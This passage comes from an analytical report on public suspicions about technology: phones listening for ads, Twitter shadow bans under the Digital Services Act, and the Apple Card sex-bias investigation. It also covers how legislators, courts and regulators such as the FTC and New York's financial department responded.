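On 9 July 2018, four Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, led by its chairman, Greg Walden, raised a more technical version of this concern in letters to the heads of Apple and of Alphabet, Google's parent company. They cited reports that phones collect "non-triggered" audio, meaning sound picked up while the phone waits for a phrase such as "Hey Siri" or "Okay Google". According to VentureBeat's *Congressional committee quizzes Apple and Alphabet on data privacy practices*, they also mentioned suggestions that other companies' apps had access to this audio and used it without telling anyone. Next TV's *GOP House Leaders Investigating Apple, Google Business Practices* reported that they wanted to know by 23 July whether the devices could listen "without a clear, unambiguous audio trigger".

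The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, noted in *Congress Asks Google, Apple About Smartphone Data Collection* that the committee asked about location tracking as well as microphones. It wanted to know whether phones tracked people's location after they had switched location services off. Location data does help advertisers, so the inquiry combined the suspicion about listening with a question about an actual practice.

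Apple replied on 7 August to the committee's letter, which contained 16 questions. Its main answer was that iPhones do not listen to their users until they say "Hey Siri" (Sumagaysay, *Apple to lawmakers*, 2018). Apple denied recording any audio while the phone waited for the phrase (Tozer, *Apple Reassures Lawmakers That, No, iPhones Aren’t Eavesdropping on Us*, 2018). It also said that users had to approve an app's access to the microphone. In its covering letter, Apple contrasted itself with companies that depend on advertising, writing that "The customer is not our product" (Peters, *Full text of Apple’s response to Congress*, 2018). The letter also mentioned that Apple had recently answered similar questions from Senator Charles Grassley.

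Alphabet would not tell reporters whether it had replied. A committee spokeswoman said both companies had been cooperative and that the committee was considering its next steps, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Apple tells lawmakers iPhones are not listening in*. The letters led to no legislation.

Apple had described how Siri was supposed to work. The committee's question deserved more credit than it got, because a phone can also listen without a clear trigger when it mistakes another sound for one. A year later, iPhone owners sued Apple over this.

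### Illinois tries to pass a law

Senator Cristina Castro introduced SB 1719 in the Illinois legislature on 15 February 2019. The original text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Keep Internet Devices Safe Act* (2019), would have barred companies from using the microphone in a phone, television, car, toy or other household device unless the user first agreed to a written policy. The policy would have had to state that the microphone would be used, how often, what kinds of sound it would pick up, and for what purpose. Companies would have had to keep the information reasonably secure, and any waiver of the law's protections would have been void. A violation would have counted as an unlawful practice under the state's consumer fraud act.

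The bill's opening findings never mention advertising, though the bill looks like a response to the belief that phones listen to people to target ads. The findings discuss the spread of voice recognition in the home and toys that can record the conversations of children playing with them. Abe Scarr of the Public Interest Research Groups, which backed the bill, told NPR Illinois in *Legislation Aims To Keep Devices From Secretly Recording You* that the bill was inspired by a 2017 FBI warning, which urged parents to be cautious about bringing internet-connected toys into the home because of the risk to children's safety and privacy.

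Scarr also said that many household gadgets were storing private conversations without consent and that somebody was making billions of dollars from it. That is close to the belief that phones listen to conversations to target advertisements. The suspicion probably helped the bill win support from people who did not own a talking doll, though it is hard to say how much. The bill would have had a respectable reason to exist even if nobody had held that belief.

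The Internet Association, a lobbying group whose members included Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook, fought the bill. Pixel Envy's *Internet Association Lobbying Group Defangs Illinois State Bill* quotes an Ars Technica report that the original wording would have let device owners complain to the attorney general or any local state's attorney, with fines of up to $50,000 a case. The association objected, among other things, that companies would face penalties when a microphone came on by accident. Pixel Envy asked why a company should escape liability for collecting personal data by mistake.

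On 10 April 2019 the Senate adopted an amendment and passed the bill by 39 votes to 14. LegiScan's *Keep Internet Devices Safe Act* (2019) lists the changes:

- Notices in a consumer agreement replaced the written policy that the user had to agree to.
- A manufacturer that did not itself switch on or use the microphone no longer had to follow the rules on microphone use.
- The findings and the link to the consumer fraud act disappeared.
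- Only the attorney general could enforce the law.

A House committee approved the weakened bill by 8 votes to 5 in May 2019. The full House never voted on it, and it died when the legislature's session ended on 13 January 2021.

The industry's objection suggests that the original version would have covered accidental recordings, which were a real problem. The amended version would mostly have added a paragraph to agreements that few people read. Neither would have covered the browsing records, location data and purchase histories that explain most uncanny advertisements. If either had passed, people would have kept seeing these advertisements and might reasonably have concluded that companies were ignoring the law.

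### The company that said it was listening

In 2023 Cox Media Group (CMG), an American radio and television broadcaster, began telling small businesses that it could listen to people's conversations, as many suspected Facebook of doing. CMG offered the service, called "Active Listening", through an arrangement with a marketing firm, MindSift. It said it could detect in real time, from conversations near smart devices, when somebody was ready to buy a product. The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026) quotes one pitch: "Creepy? Sure. Great for marketing? Definitely."

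The investigative site 404 Media exposed the service and in 2024 published a leaked pitch deck that named Google, Facebook and Amazon among CMG's data sources. Amazon said it had never worked with CMG on the programme, Google and Meta cut ties with CMG, and CMG said it had discontinued the product "to avoid misperception". People who believed their phones were listening saw this as the proof they had been waiting for.

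The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2024) read the same deck and came to the opposite conclusion. The early slides were about voice data, but the last two explained that a customer had to upload records of past buyers, pick out the best-performing keywords and put a tracking pixel on the company's website, as in ordinary targeted advertising. Willison guessed that the marketing team had invented an impressive name for this process, got carried away by the metaphor and written slides to match. Other observers were less sure. New Atlas, in an article that otherwise argues against the listening belief, supposed that the service used the snippets of speech that phones upload after someone calls a voice assistant.

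The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced its findings in May 2026. According to its complaints against CMG, MindSift and a third firm, 1010 Digital Works, the service used no voice data. The companies bought lists of email addresses from data brokers and resold them at a significant markup. The local targeting was also false. CMG had advertised territories with a radius of as little as 10 miles, but the people on the lists lived all over the country, and only a fraction were near the advertiser.

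The companies had also told customers that the people being overheard had opted in. When sceptical customers asked how, CMG answered that people had accepted terms of service when they set up a device or downloaded an app. The FTC said that clicking through mandatory terms is not opt-in consent to something so invasive. It added that if the service had worked as advertised, collecting and using people's voice data without adequate consent would itself have broken the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices.

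CMG agreed to pay $880,000 and the two smaller firms $25,000 each, $930,000 in all. The FTC made the settlements final in August 2026. CMG did not admit wrongdoing and said its local marketing team had relied on a vendor's materials. Because the companies settled, no court has tested the FTC's allegations. They are still good evidence about what the service did, since the FTC had the authority to bring the more serious charge of actually recording people, and every reason to prefer it.

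The settlement money goes to CMG's customers, the small businesses that paid for eavesdropping and received email lists instead. Nobody had been overheard, so there was nobody else to compensate for eavesdropping. For the next 20 years, CMG may not misrepresent its services, its use of voice data or people's consent, but the order still allows it to sell the same kind of list if it describes the list accurately.

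The statement about consent matters to anyone who still fears that their phone is listening, because it means that the FTC considers such listening illegal under existing law and that a company could not make it legal by burying a sentence in its terms. The amended Illinois bill would have accepted notices in a consumer agreement. Although the listening in the FTC's case never happened, the agency took a stricter line on consent than the legislators who had set out to stop the practice.

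### Accidental recordings

Voice assistants did record people who had not called them. Assistants such as Siri and Google Assistant sometimes mistake other speech for their wake phrase, an error engineers call a false accept. The device then acts as if someone had given it a command and may send the audio that follows to the company. This is a small control failure, because the owner usually doesn't know it has happened.

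The case against Apple, *Lopez v. Apple*, began in 2019. Users said that Siri had switched itself on without "Hey Siri" and recorded private conversations, and that Apple had passed recordings to outside contractors for quality checks. Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle, according to Associated Press' *Apple agrees to pay $95 million to settle lawsuit alleging Siri eavesdrops* (2025). Judge Jeffrey White gave the settlement final approval in October 2025, as reported in *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million* by Lowey, one of the law firms that represented the users. Payments began in January 2026. Apple also agreed to delete the individual Siri recordings it had collected before October 2019, according to OpenClassActions' *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You*.

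Google settled a similar case for $68 million in January 2026. A federal judge gave the deal preliminary approval in March and scheduled the final hearing for 1 October, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Google Assistant $68 Million Privacy Settlement Gets First Nod* (2026). The users asked for final approval in August.

Both lawsuits included a claim about advertising. Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026) reports that users objected to receiving advertisements after false accepts (accidental activations), and IBTimes UK's *Apple's Siri Payments Begin After Claims the Assistant Recorded Personal Moments* mentions a similar allegation against Apple. This is a narrow version of the listening belief, in which the microphone comes on by mistake and the recorded words influence an advertisement. It is more plausible than constant eavesdropping,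 and the tests that looked for audio leaving ordinary apps provide little evidence about it. But both companies denied wrongdoing, and the settlements left the claim unresolved. The payments are evidence that the users had a case worth settling, but not that a conversation ever produced an advertisement.

### Eavesdropping without a microphone

In August 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco found that Meta had eavesdropped on women who used Flo, an app for tracking periods and pregnancies. The eavesdropping involved data from the app, not recordings of their voices. Flo's developer, Flo Health, had built Facebook software into the app. When a user answered questions about her cycle or whether she wanted to become pregnant, the software sent Facebook information about what she had done in the app.

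The women sued under the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 law written with wiretaps and hidden recorders in mind. It forbids using an electronic device to eavesdrop on or record a confidential communication without every participant's consent. The jury accepted that a woman's answers to an app could be such a communication and that Facebook's code could be used to eavesdrop on it. Google, which faced similar claims, and Flo Health settled before the verdict. Meta rejected the jury's conclusion.

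This case comes the closest of these to the harm people fear from a listening phone, because a company obtained intimate information that users thought they were sharing privately. It also shows how a real case can strengthen a false belief. A reader who sees only that a jury found Meta had eavesdropped will probably think of a microphone, but denying Flo access to the microphone would not have protected its users.

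### Does the myth draw attention from real threats?

Willison has argued for years that the belief that phones eavesdrop is harmful. People who care about privacy need to know what is really happening, he writes, so that they can campaign for laws against the worst abuses. He also thinks the belief makes people distrust their phones needlessly and breeds cynicism, since anyone who is sure that phones eavesdrop and sees nobody stopping it may decide that nothing can be fixed. His most serious charge concerns displacement among ordinary people rather than officials. They may ignore real threats, he argues, "because they've already decided to tolerate made up ones".

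Willison rejects the usual reply that the belief is a useful approximation. Phones do collect a great deal of information to target advertisements, and according to this reply, if a story about microphones makes people realize that, there is little harm in the story being wrong about the method.

The reply is right about the general direction, and the Flo verdict suggests that "eavesdropping" is a reasonable word for some of what companies do. But the idea that phones listen is a poor guide to action. It leads people to switch off microphone access, which has no effect on tracking pixels or data brokers, and it leads legislators to regulate microphones, as in Illinois. Companies can also truthfully deny it, as Zuckerberg did.

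Willison offers no evidence for his claim that people end up ignoring real threats, and there is reason to doubt it. Someone who believes the microphone story may be more willing to support a law against data brokers than someone who has never thought about the subject. The 2023 survey by Segijn and colleagues doesn't settle this, because it asked people what they believed but not what they wanted done about it.

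### Which steps the evidence supports

The belief that phones listen to their users is common, and the evidence contradicts its usual form, so it easily passes the first of the four tests for the distortion claim.

It is much less clear whether the belief that phones listen to people shapes what they demand. Senator Peters heard the stories from constituents but described them as evidence of distrust, and his account doesn't show whether people wanted a law about microphones or simply wanted Facebook brought under control. The Illinois campaigners had another source for their concern.

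The belief that phones listen to people reached officials but had little effect there. It led to a question at a hearing, helped prompt a set of letters, and may have helped one bill pass one chamber of a state legislature before the bill died. The FTC instead brought a case against companies that exploited the belief, and they had to pay money for claiming it was true.

There is almost no evidence that concern about listening phones displaced other work on privacy. Peters noted in the August 2019 letter that Facebook had just completed a $5 billion settlement with the FTC over its privacy practices, so the same regulator was pursuing the real failures in a far larger case than the one against Cox. In 2021 the FTC also settled with Flo Health over its sharing of health data, four years before the jury's verdict. The House committee asked about location tracking in the same letters as microphones.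 No privacy bill is known to have lost its place to one about listening phones. The closest thing to displacement was in Illinois, where some of the effort that went into a microphone bill could have gone into one about data brokers. But the legislative history of SB 1719 doesn't show that anyone had such a bill ready, and the lobby that weakened the microphone bill would presumably have fought that one as well.

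## Shadow bans: a suspicion that was partly right

People who think their phones listen to them have mostly ignored company denials that the evidence supports. Company denials of shadow banning were less reliable. Users of Twitter, Instagram and other platforms complained for years that companies were showing their posts to fewer people without telling them. The companies denied it, but at least one relied on a definition of shadow banning that left out most of what users were complaining about.

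### How a post loses its audience without disappearing

The software behind a feed collects posts that a user might see, predicts how likely the user is to like or reply to each one, and sorts the posts by a score based on those predictions. A company can reduce a post's reach by keeping the account out of the pool of recommendations, dropping it from search results, or multiplying its posts' scores by a number below one. The post stays on the author's profile and looks normal to the author.

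A modest penalty can have a large effect. Suppose an app ranks 500 posts for a reader, who looks at the first 30. The reader will see a post ranked 20th. If the platform halves that post's score, it might drop to 150th, where the reader will never see it.

In *Do Not Recommend*, Gillespie (2022) treats reducing a post's visibility as a form of content moderation, like removing the post. YouTube and Facebook have acknowledged the practice most clearly, in their policies on "borderline content."

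Users who suspect a shadow ban can usually see only their view counts. If posts that normally get 1,000 views suddenly get 400, the platform may have restricted the account. But the posts may also have been dull, a big news story may have crowded them out, or the company may have changed the ranking for everyone. Ranking software also shows a post to fewer people when it gets little early interest, so an unpopular post can look like a deliberately restricted one.

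Nearly one in ten American social media users believe a platform has shadow banned them, most often for their views on politics or social issues, according to a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group. Some are probably wrong, since they had little evidence beyond view counts. *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem*, which describes the survey, also mentions a Facebook patent for hiding scam posts that uses the term "shadow ban", though Meta said its patents don't necessarily cover technology it uses.

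### What Twitter denied

In July 2018 the technology site Gizmodo noticed that Twitter's search box had stopped suggesting some accounts as users typed their names. Vice News then reported that prominent Republicans were among those affected. On 26 July President Trump accused Twitter of "SHADOW BANNING" them, called the practice "discriminatory and illegal" and promised to look into it (Greenberg, *Shadow banning*, PolitiFact fact-check, 2018).

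Two Twitter executives, Vijaya Gadde and Kayvon Beykpour, replied that evening in a blog post quoted in *Twitter and Shadow Banning* (2018). They defined shadow banning as "deliberately making someone's content undiscoverable to everyone except the person who posted it", without that person's knowledge. They wrote "We do not shadow ban" and added that users could always see tweets from accounts they followed, "although you may have to do more work to find them".

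Under this definition, Twitter could hide an account from search and from everyone who didn't follow it, without telling the owner, and still truthfully say that it did not shadow ban. PolitiFact used a much broader definition, covering any practice that limits someone's reach, which is closer to what users meant. The executives did say that Twitter ranked tweets and search results and took account of bad-faith behaviour. A careful reader could have worked out from this that Twitter reduced some people's reach, but most people would have remembered the denial.

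More evidence came out after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and gave selected journalists access to internal records, which became known as the Twitter Files. On 8 December 2022, one of the journalists, Bari Weiss, published a thread on what staff called "visibility filtering" (summarized in Capitalisn't's *What's actually in the Twitter Files*, 2023). Her screenshots showed labels that staff could attach to an account. Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford professor who had opposed Covid lockdowns, was on a "Trends Blacklist", the talk-show host Dan Bongino was on a "Search Blacklist", and the conservative activist Charlie Kirk had the label "Do Not Amplify".

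Beykpour, who had left the company by then, objected that Twitter had never denied reducing the reach of some posts. That is a fair reading of the 2018 post, but the users who complained were right that Twitter restricted particular accounts without telling their owners.

### How denials made users doubt themselves

Kelley Cotter, who studies how people understand algorithms, interviewed Instagram influencers about shadow bans for *Shadowbanning is not a thing* (2023). The title comes from a remark by Instagram's Adam Mosseri. Influencers had seen sudden drops in reach on harmless posts and suspected that the platform was suppressing them. When the company denied it, they found the denial hard to rebut because only the company could see the algorithm. Some began to doubt what they had observed.

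Cotter calls this "black box gaslighting": a platform uses its apparent authority on its own algorithms to undermine users' confidence in what they know, and so weakens credible criticism. The interviews are good evidence that influencers doubted what they knew, but they can't show whether Instagram had restricted any particular influencer. "Gaslighting" also suggests an intent to mislead. Even if the effect on the influencer is much the same, a spokesperson who has a narrow definition of shadow banning in mind may be sincere.

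### Checking 2.5 million profiles

Outsiders can look for signs of some restrictions, for example by typing an account's name into the search box to see whether it comes up. In April 2020, Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (*Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, 2020) used software to examine more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles for three kinds of restriction. The software checked whether search suggestions left out the account, whether search results left out its tweets, and whether Twitter hid its replies in conversations.

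In a random sample of accounts opened before 2015, 2.34% had at least one restriction, compared with 0.50% of accounts belonging to members of the French parliament's lower house.

Twitter had sometimes blamed such restrictions on bugs, so the researchers tested whether a bug that hit accounts at random could produce the pattern they found. They concluded that this was statistically unlikely, because restricted accounts clustered among people who interacted with one another. In a made-up example, if a bug restricted 2.34% of accounts at random, someone who interacts with 30 accounts would find 0.7 of them restricted on average, and only about one in 1,600 such groups would include five or more. If groups like that are common, the restrictions are not random.

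The clusters do not show why accounts were shadow banned. People who talk to each other often behave alike, so a rule against certain behaviour would produce clusters, and so would a system that penalized accounts for whom they interacted with. A faulty rule could also produce them, so the audit is evidence against a random bug but not against a systematic one. Le Merrer and colleagues did not analyse what the accounts had posted, and they took a single snapshot. They probably undercounted shadow bans, since their tests could not detect whether an account's posts were scored lower in other people's feeds.

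The 2.34% figure also doesn't show that the one in ten Americans who think a platform has shadow banned them are wrong. The survey question covered any platform and any time in the past, while the audit covered a few kinds of restriction on Twitter in one month.

### Did Twitter target one political side?

Trump's version of the theory also claimed that Twitter restricted Republicans because of their party. The evidence for this is much weaker. In 2018 it was mainly that the search box left out several Republicans while comparable Democrats reportedly still appeared.

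Twitter said its software judged the behaviour around a tweet, not the opinion in it. In an article that MacSurfer carried, a spokesperson gave the example of 45 "trolly" accounts each replying to somebody a hundred times. According to *Twitter* (2018), a post on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, the executives said the congressmen had lost visibility because accounts that Twitter was trying to suppress had engaged with them. Twitter had an obvious interest in giving this explanation, but it fits the clusters that Le Merrer and colleagues found two years later. Beykpour said the company had fixed the problem.

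Gizmodo's *Twitter Responds to Claims of 'Shadow Banning'* blamed Vice for presenting a minor change to search as a partisan one. That is a little too easy on Twitter. A rule that doesn't depend on opinions can still affect one party more if that party's politicians attract more of the accounts that the software rates as untrustworthy. A politician who loses visibility this way has a legitimate complaint even if nobody at the company intended it.

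The Twitter Files show that Twitter restricted some well-known conservatives. They don't show how it treated comparable people on the left, because Weiss published examples, not a count of labelled accounts by political side. Musk also picked the journalists, and Digital Planet's *How Elon Musk is changing what you see on Twitter* argued that he was giving priority to the company's image on the American right.

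Twitter's own researchers had reported in 2021 that its ranked timeline amplified politicians of the mainstream right more than those of the left in six of the seven countries they studied. They measured what the ranking boosted, not whom the staff restricted, so both findings could be true. Still, their result is hard to reconcile with a general policy of burying conservatives. The audit can't settle the matter, since 0.50% of a 577-member chamber is at most three people, far too few to compare parties.

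People with very different politics make similar complaints, and each group notices its own lost reach but cannot see anyone else's. University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning* (2024) describes surveys and interviews with users of different races, genders and sexual orientations who believed that platforms had shadow banned them. It notes that the findings fit earlier research on platforms disproportionately moderating marginalized people, particularly Black and transgender users.

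### The duty to give reasons

Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, requires a platform to give the affected user a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when it restricts the visibility of a post, including by demotion. The law's preamble uses the term "shadow banning". The statement of reasons must describe the restriction and its duration, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the legal or contractual ground, and how to appeal. These duties have applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024.

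The article covers only restrictions that a platform imposes because it considers content illegal or against its terms. If the software ranks a post low because it predicts that few people will like it, the author is not entitled to an explanation. The user whose views fell from 1,000 to 400 could now take the lack of a notice as a sign that the platform had not restricted the account, but only if platforms reliably send notices.

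### Danny Mekić against X

On 11 October 2023, Danny Mekić, a legal academic and privacy activist in Amsterdam, posted on X, formerly Twitter, about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse material. X's software for detecting posts associated with child sexual exploitation restricted his whole account in response. X stopped suggesting his name, left his posts out of search results and kept them from the timelines of people who didn't follow him. X didn't notify him, and he learned of the restrictions two days later from other users.

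Mekić learned of the restriction only because other people had searched for him. He wrote to X and got a standard reply. In January 2024 X's lawyers confirmed that the post had triggered a temporary restriction, which X lifted after finding no violation. This was a small alignment failure, because software meant to catch child abusers had restricted a critic of a law against child abuse.

Mekić sued X without a lawyer, through the European small claims procedure. The Court of Amsterdam (2024) held on 5 July that X's restrictions fell under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act and that its messages to him did not meet the requirements. X argued that it could not explain itself to everyone at its scale. The judge replied that large platforms have greater obligations under the Act.

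Mekić won less than the court's reasoning might suggest. The judge declined to formally declare that X had broken Article 17, because Mekić now knew the reasons for the restriction and had claimed no harm from the breach. The court declared that X had breached its contract with him as a paying subscriber and awarded him $1.87, about six days of his $9.68 monthly subscription. It also ordered X to give him a working point of contact, with a penalty of €100 for each day of delay, up to €100,000.

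In *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, Leerssen (2024) calls this the first ruling on shadow banning under Article 17 and the first award of damages under the Act. The second claim is overstated, since the $1.87 was for breach of contract. More importantly, Leerssen rightly notes that Mekić could prove his case because anyone can check what a search box shows. A user whose posts are only ranked lower may be unable to prove it without help from regulators, auditors or researchers with access to the platform's data.

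Data protection law has forced X to disclose more. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the same court ordered X in a parallel case to disclose Mekić's "reputation scores", the labels on his account and notes from Guano, the internal system that logs moderation actions. The order carried a penalty of €4,000 for each day of delay. X released the notes with large parts blacked out as trade secrets. On 14 April 2026, after reading the full notes, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected most of those redactions, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). The court let X withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions.

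### Enforcement since the ruling

Regulators have done less than the courts. On 18 March 2025, the Dutch regulator ACM refused Mekić's request for enforcement against X. Asked about this in parliament, the Dutch state secretary for justice said that the ACM sets its own priorities and may count an ongoing lawsuit as a reason not to act (van Bruggen, 2026, *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*). Going to court may therefore make the regulator less likely to help a user.

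The European Commission supervises the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million in its first decision finding a breach of the Act. The case covered paid checkmarks, an advertising archive and researchers' access to data. Only data access bears on shadow bans, because outside researchers need such data to detect demotion. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that it remains unsettled whether individuals can enforce the Act in court themselves.

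The Commission's investigation of Meta, which began in 2024, included the demotion of political content and compliance with Article 17, the duty to give reasons. At the end of November 2026, Meta avoided a fine by promising improvements, according to CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes easier ways to report illegal posts and contest moderation decisions. Those duties are separate from the duty to give reasons.

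People can appeal a restriction only if they know about it. Instagram now has an Account Status page that is supposed to tell them. *Sexy jail and performative transparency* (Are, 2026) surveyed 100 people who post pole-dancing content about how well Instagram's notices and appeals work, and judged the transparency to be mostly for show.

### Treating a complaint as a report

The distortion claim fails at its first step here, at least for the plain version of the theory, because platforms did reduce people's reach without telling them. There is also no sign that the issue took effort away from other failures. European enforcement in the first half of 2026 centred on child safety and addictive design, according to *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate.

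The partisan version of the suspicion had worse results. In 2021 Florida passed a law that, among other things, barred large platforms from shadow banning political candidates. A federal judge blocked it the day before it was due to take effect, and in 2024 the Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether the law was constitutional. The law protected politicians, who already reach more people than most users do, whereas the European rule protects anyone whose post a platform demotes for breaking its rules, without requiring proof of motive.

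A complaint like Trump's combines three claims that need separate checks. Anyone can check within a minute whether an account comes up in search. The company's records can confirm or refute that the platform restricted the account, as they did for Mekić. Showing that politics was the reason requires a comparison with similar accounts on the other side, which no individual user can make. An official who dismissed the whole complaint in 2018 because the motive was unproven would also have dismissed the part that was true.

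## The Apple Card: a complaint of bias and what the regulator found

Outsiders could not test whether Twitter restricted Republicans more than comparable Democrats because they had no data on both groups. Bank regulators can demand such data, and New York's did so after customers of the Apple Card, a credit card from Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs, accused the card's software of discriminating against women.

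### Twenty times the credit limit

The card came out on 20 August 2019. Apple advertised it as "created by Apple, not a bank", but Goldman decided who got credit and how much. On 7 November David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the programming tool Ruby on Rails, called the card sexist on Twitter. He and his wife Jamie filed joint tax returns, had been married for a long time and lived in a state that treats most of what spouses acquire as jointly owned. Yet "Apple's black box algorithm thinks I deserve 20x the credit limit she does", he wrote (quoted in Telford, Washington Post, 2019). Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak added that his limit was ten times his wife's even though they had no separate accounts or assets (Los Angeles Times, *Apple gets in trouble over the ‘sexism’ of its new Apple Card*, 2019).

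Jamie Heinemeier Hansson (2019) wrote in *About the Apple Card* that the card's representatives had told her "It's just the algorithm" and "It's just your credit score". She said that she had never paid late, had a much longer credit history in the United States than her husband, David, and had a higher credit score. After David's posts spread, a manager raised her limit to match his without any real explanation. This embarrassed her because other women with the same complaint had no famous husband.

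The folk theory was that the algorithm discriminated by sex. It had some basis in fact, because some spouses who shared their finances got very different credit limits and the staff could not tell them why. Bias was a reasonable guess, given that American lenders typically required a woman to provide a male co-signer until the 1970s.

Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, collected 2,408 tweets about the case and found that activity peaked within a week. They treat it as an audit by users, and RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019) likewise calls David's thread "a rather tidy example of an algorithm audit". That description is generous, because a good audit changes one thing at a time, whereas spouses can differ in much besides sex, and the people who replied were mostly those with a story to tell.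 The journalists Wieczner and Morris (2019) described the opposite case, in which Wieczner's limit was $20,000 and her husband's was $7,500, though their credit scores were nearly identical.

Goldman answered that it did not collect or consider applicants' gender or marital status. Linda Lacewell, who headed New York's financial regulator, dismissed this defence and announced an investigation within two days of the first post. Senator Elizabeth Warren and the Senate Finance Committee also took an interest, according to Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry.

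### How spouses who share everything can get different limits

Suppose Maria and Tom share a bank account and a house. The mortgage, a car loan and two credit cards are in Tom's name. Maria has one card of her own and is an authorized user on one of Tom's, which means she can spend on his account. When Tom opened that account, the card company checked his credit record but not hers, and he is generally the one who owes the money.

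Lenders assess applicants individually rather than as a household. Tom's file shows years of repaying several kinds of debt. Maria's shows one card and an account on which she is only an authorized user, and lenders may give that account less weight. A formula with no information about either person's sex can easily offer Tom far more credit. *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (New York State Department of Financial Services, 2021) describes couples much like this one and notes that many people wrongly believe sharing finances entitles spouses to equal terms.

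The Apple Card did not allow authorized users at the time, so each spouse had to apply separately. With most other cards, Tom would have added Maria to his account, and neither would have learned what a bank would offer her based on her own record.

Jamie's case fits this explanation less well, because she said she had the longer credit history and the better score. But lenders use many different scores, and the one a customer sees may not be the one the bank uses. She also wrote that she had no debts, so her file may have held few loans to judge her by. These are guesses, because the department did not publish the reasons for any individual's limit.

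### How sex can affect a decision that leaves it out

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars American lenders from considering sex or marital status. But a harmless-looking variable can stand in for a protected trait, as the legal scholar Sandra Wachter explains in ITPro's *How to spot*, so a model can pick up a person's sex without ever receiving it. A reader quoted in *Apple Card's Outsourced Algorithm* (2019), a blog post on the case, suggested that whether someone is the primary holder of a card could be one such variable. If husbands open most couples' accounts, a formula that rewards primary holders will favour men.

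Excluding gender from the data can increase discrimination in lending, as Kelley and Ovchinnikov found in a study summarized in *Why Talking about ethics is not enough* (2021). To see one way this could happen, suppose that among applicants with short credit records, 95% of women and 85% of men repay. With equal numbers of women and men, a model that ignores gender gives every applicant a 90% chance of repaying. A lender that requires 92% then rejects them all, including the women, who would have qualified at 95%.

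### What the department examined

The department looked for two kinds of discrimination: disparate treatment, which means intentionally using sex or another prohibited trait in a decision, and disparate impact, which means applying a neutral-looking policy that produces unequal outcomes. The investigators read several thousand pages of records from Apple and Goldman, and interviewed witnesses and applicants who had complained. They found no policy of giving women lower credit limits and no evidence that the bank judged women by different standards.

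To test for disparate impact, the department's examiners analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, covering the period from the card's launch to the first complaints. They used regression, a standard statistical method for separating the effects of several factors. The department did not publish its equation, but in its simplest form such a test looks like this:

credit limit = a + b × credit score + c × income + … + d × woman

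The last variable is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, so d is the gap between women and men with the same score, income and so on. If d were −500, women would be getting $500 less than similar men. The department found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes and concluded that Goldman had not broken fair lending law.

The department also asked Goldman to explain its decision on each person who had complained to it. The bank could do so every time, citing factors such as income, existing debt or missed payments. The algorithm was therefore less of a black box than David had supposed, but the bank had not given its customers these explanations. Federal law requires lenders to explain a refusal of credit, but not a low limit.

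The department criticized Goldman for this lack of transparency and for making customers wait six months before they could appeal. It blamed the rush to launch the card by a particular date. Goldman had scrapped the waiting period within days of the first complaints, and the Apple Card website had since begun to explain which data went into a decision. In June 2020 the companies also started a programme to help rejected applicants improve their credit. More than 70,000 people enrolled, and nearly 5,000 of them had been approved by the time of the report.

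### What such a comparison can miss

Suppose a bank offers a $10,000 credit limit to anyone with a mortgage in their own name and $4,000 to anyone without one. If 80 of 100 husbands and 50 of 100 wives have their names on a mortgage, the husbands' average limit is $8,800 and the wives' is $7,000, a gap of $1,800. A regression that controls for mortgages will find no gap, because husbands and wives with the same mortgage status get the same limit.

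Whether that is unfair depends partly on whether a mortgage predicts repayment, and does so equally well for both sexes. Checking this requires comparing credit limits with what people later repaid. The department described no such test, and its data covered applications from only about eleven weeks, too short a time to see who would default. It did acknowledge that the income, assets and credit history lenders may lawfully consider reflect a long history of discrimination, so credit scores can perpetuate past inequality.

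Another difficulty is that Goldman did not record applicants' sex. Wired argued in *The Apple Card Didn't 'See' Gender—and That's the Problem* that this makes bias much harder to test for, because an auditor has to infer sex from other information. The department did not explain how its examiners told women from men. But even if they misclassified 5% of each sex, the measured gap would be 90% of the true one, assuming equal numbers of men and women. With hundreds of thousands of applicants, a large gap would still have shown up.

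Liz O'Sullivan, writing in TechCrunch in August 2021, said the department's audit "fell far short of the standards held by modern algorithm auditors", as Li and colleagues report. The criticism is fair, because the department had published only part of its method and nobody outside could check the result. But O'Sullivan also had "no doubt" that this algorithm and every other credit-scoring algorithm on the market discriminated. The audit's weakness does not support that claim, since a poor test that finds nothing shows neither that the algorithm discriminated nor that it didn't. If O'Sullivan meant that all credit scoring passes on past inequality, the department largely agreed, but the 2019 posts had accused this particular card of being sexist.

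The evidence therefore contradicts the claim that Goldman treated women worse than men with similar credit records, at least in New York in the card's first weeks. It does not show that women as a group got the same limits as men.

### An accusation that outlived the finding

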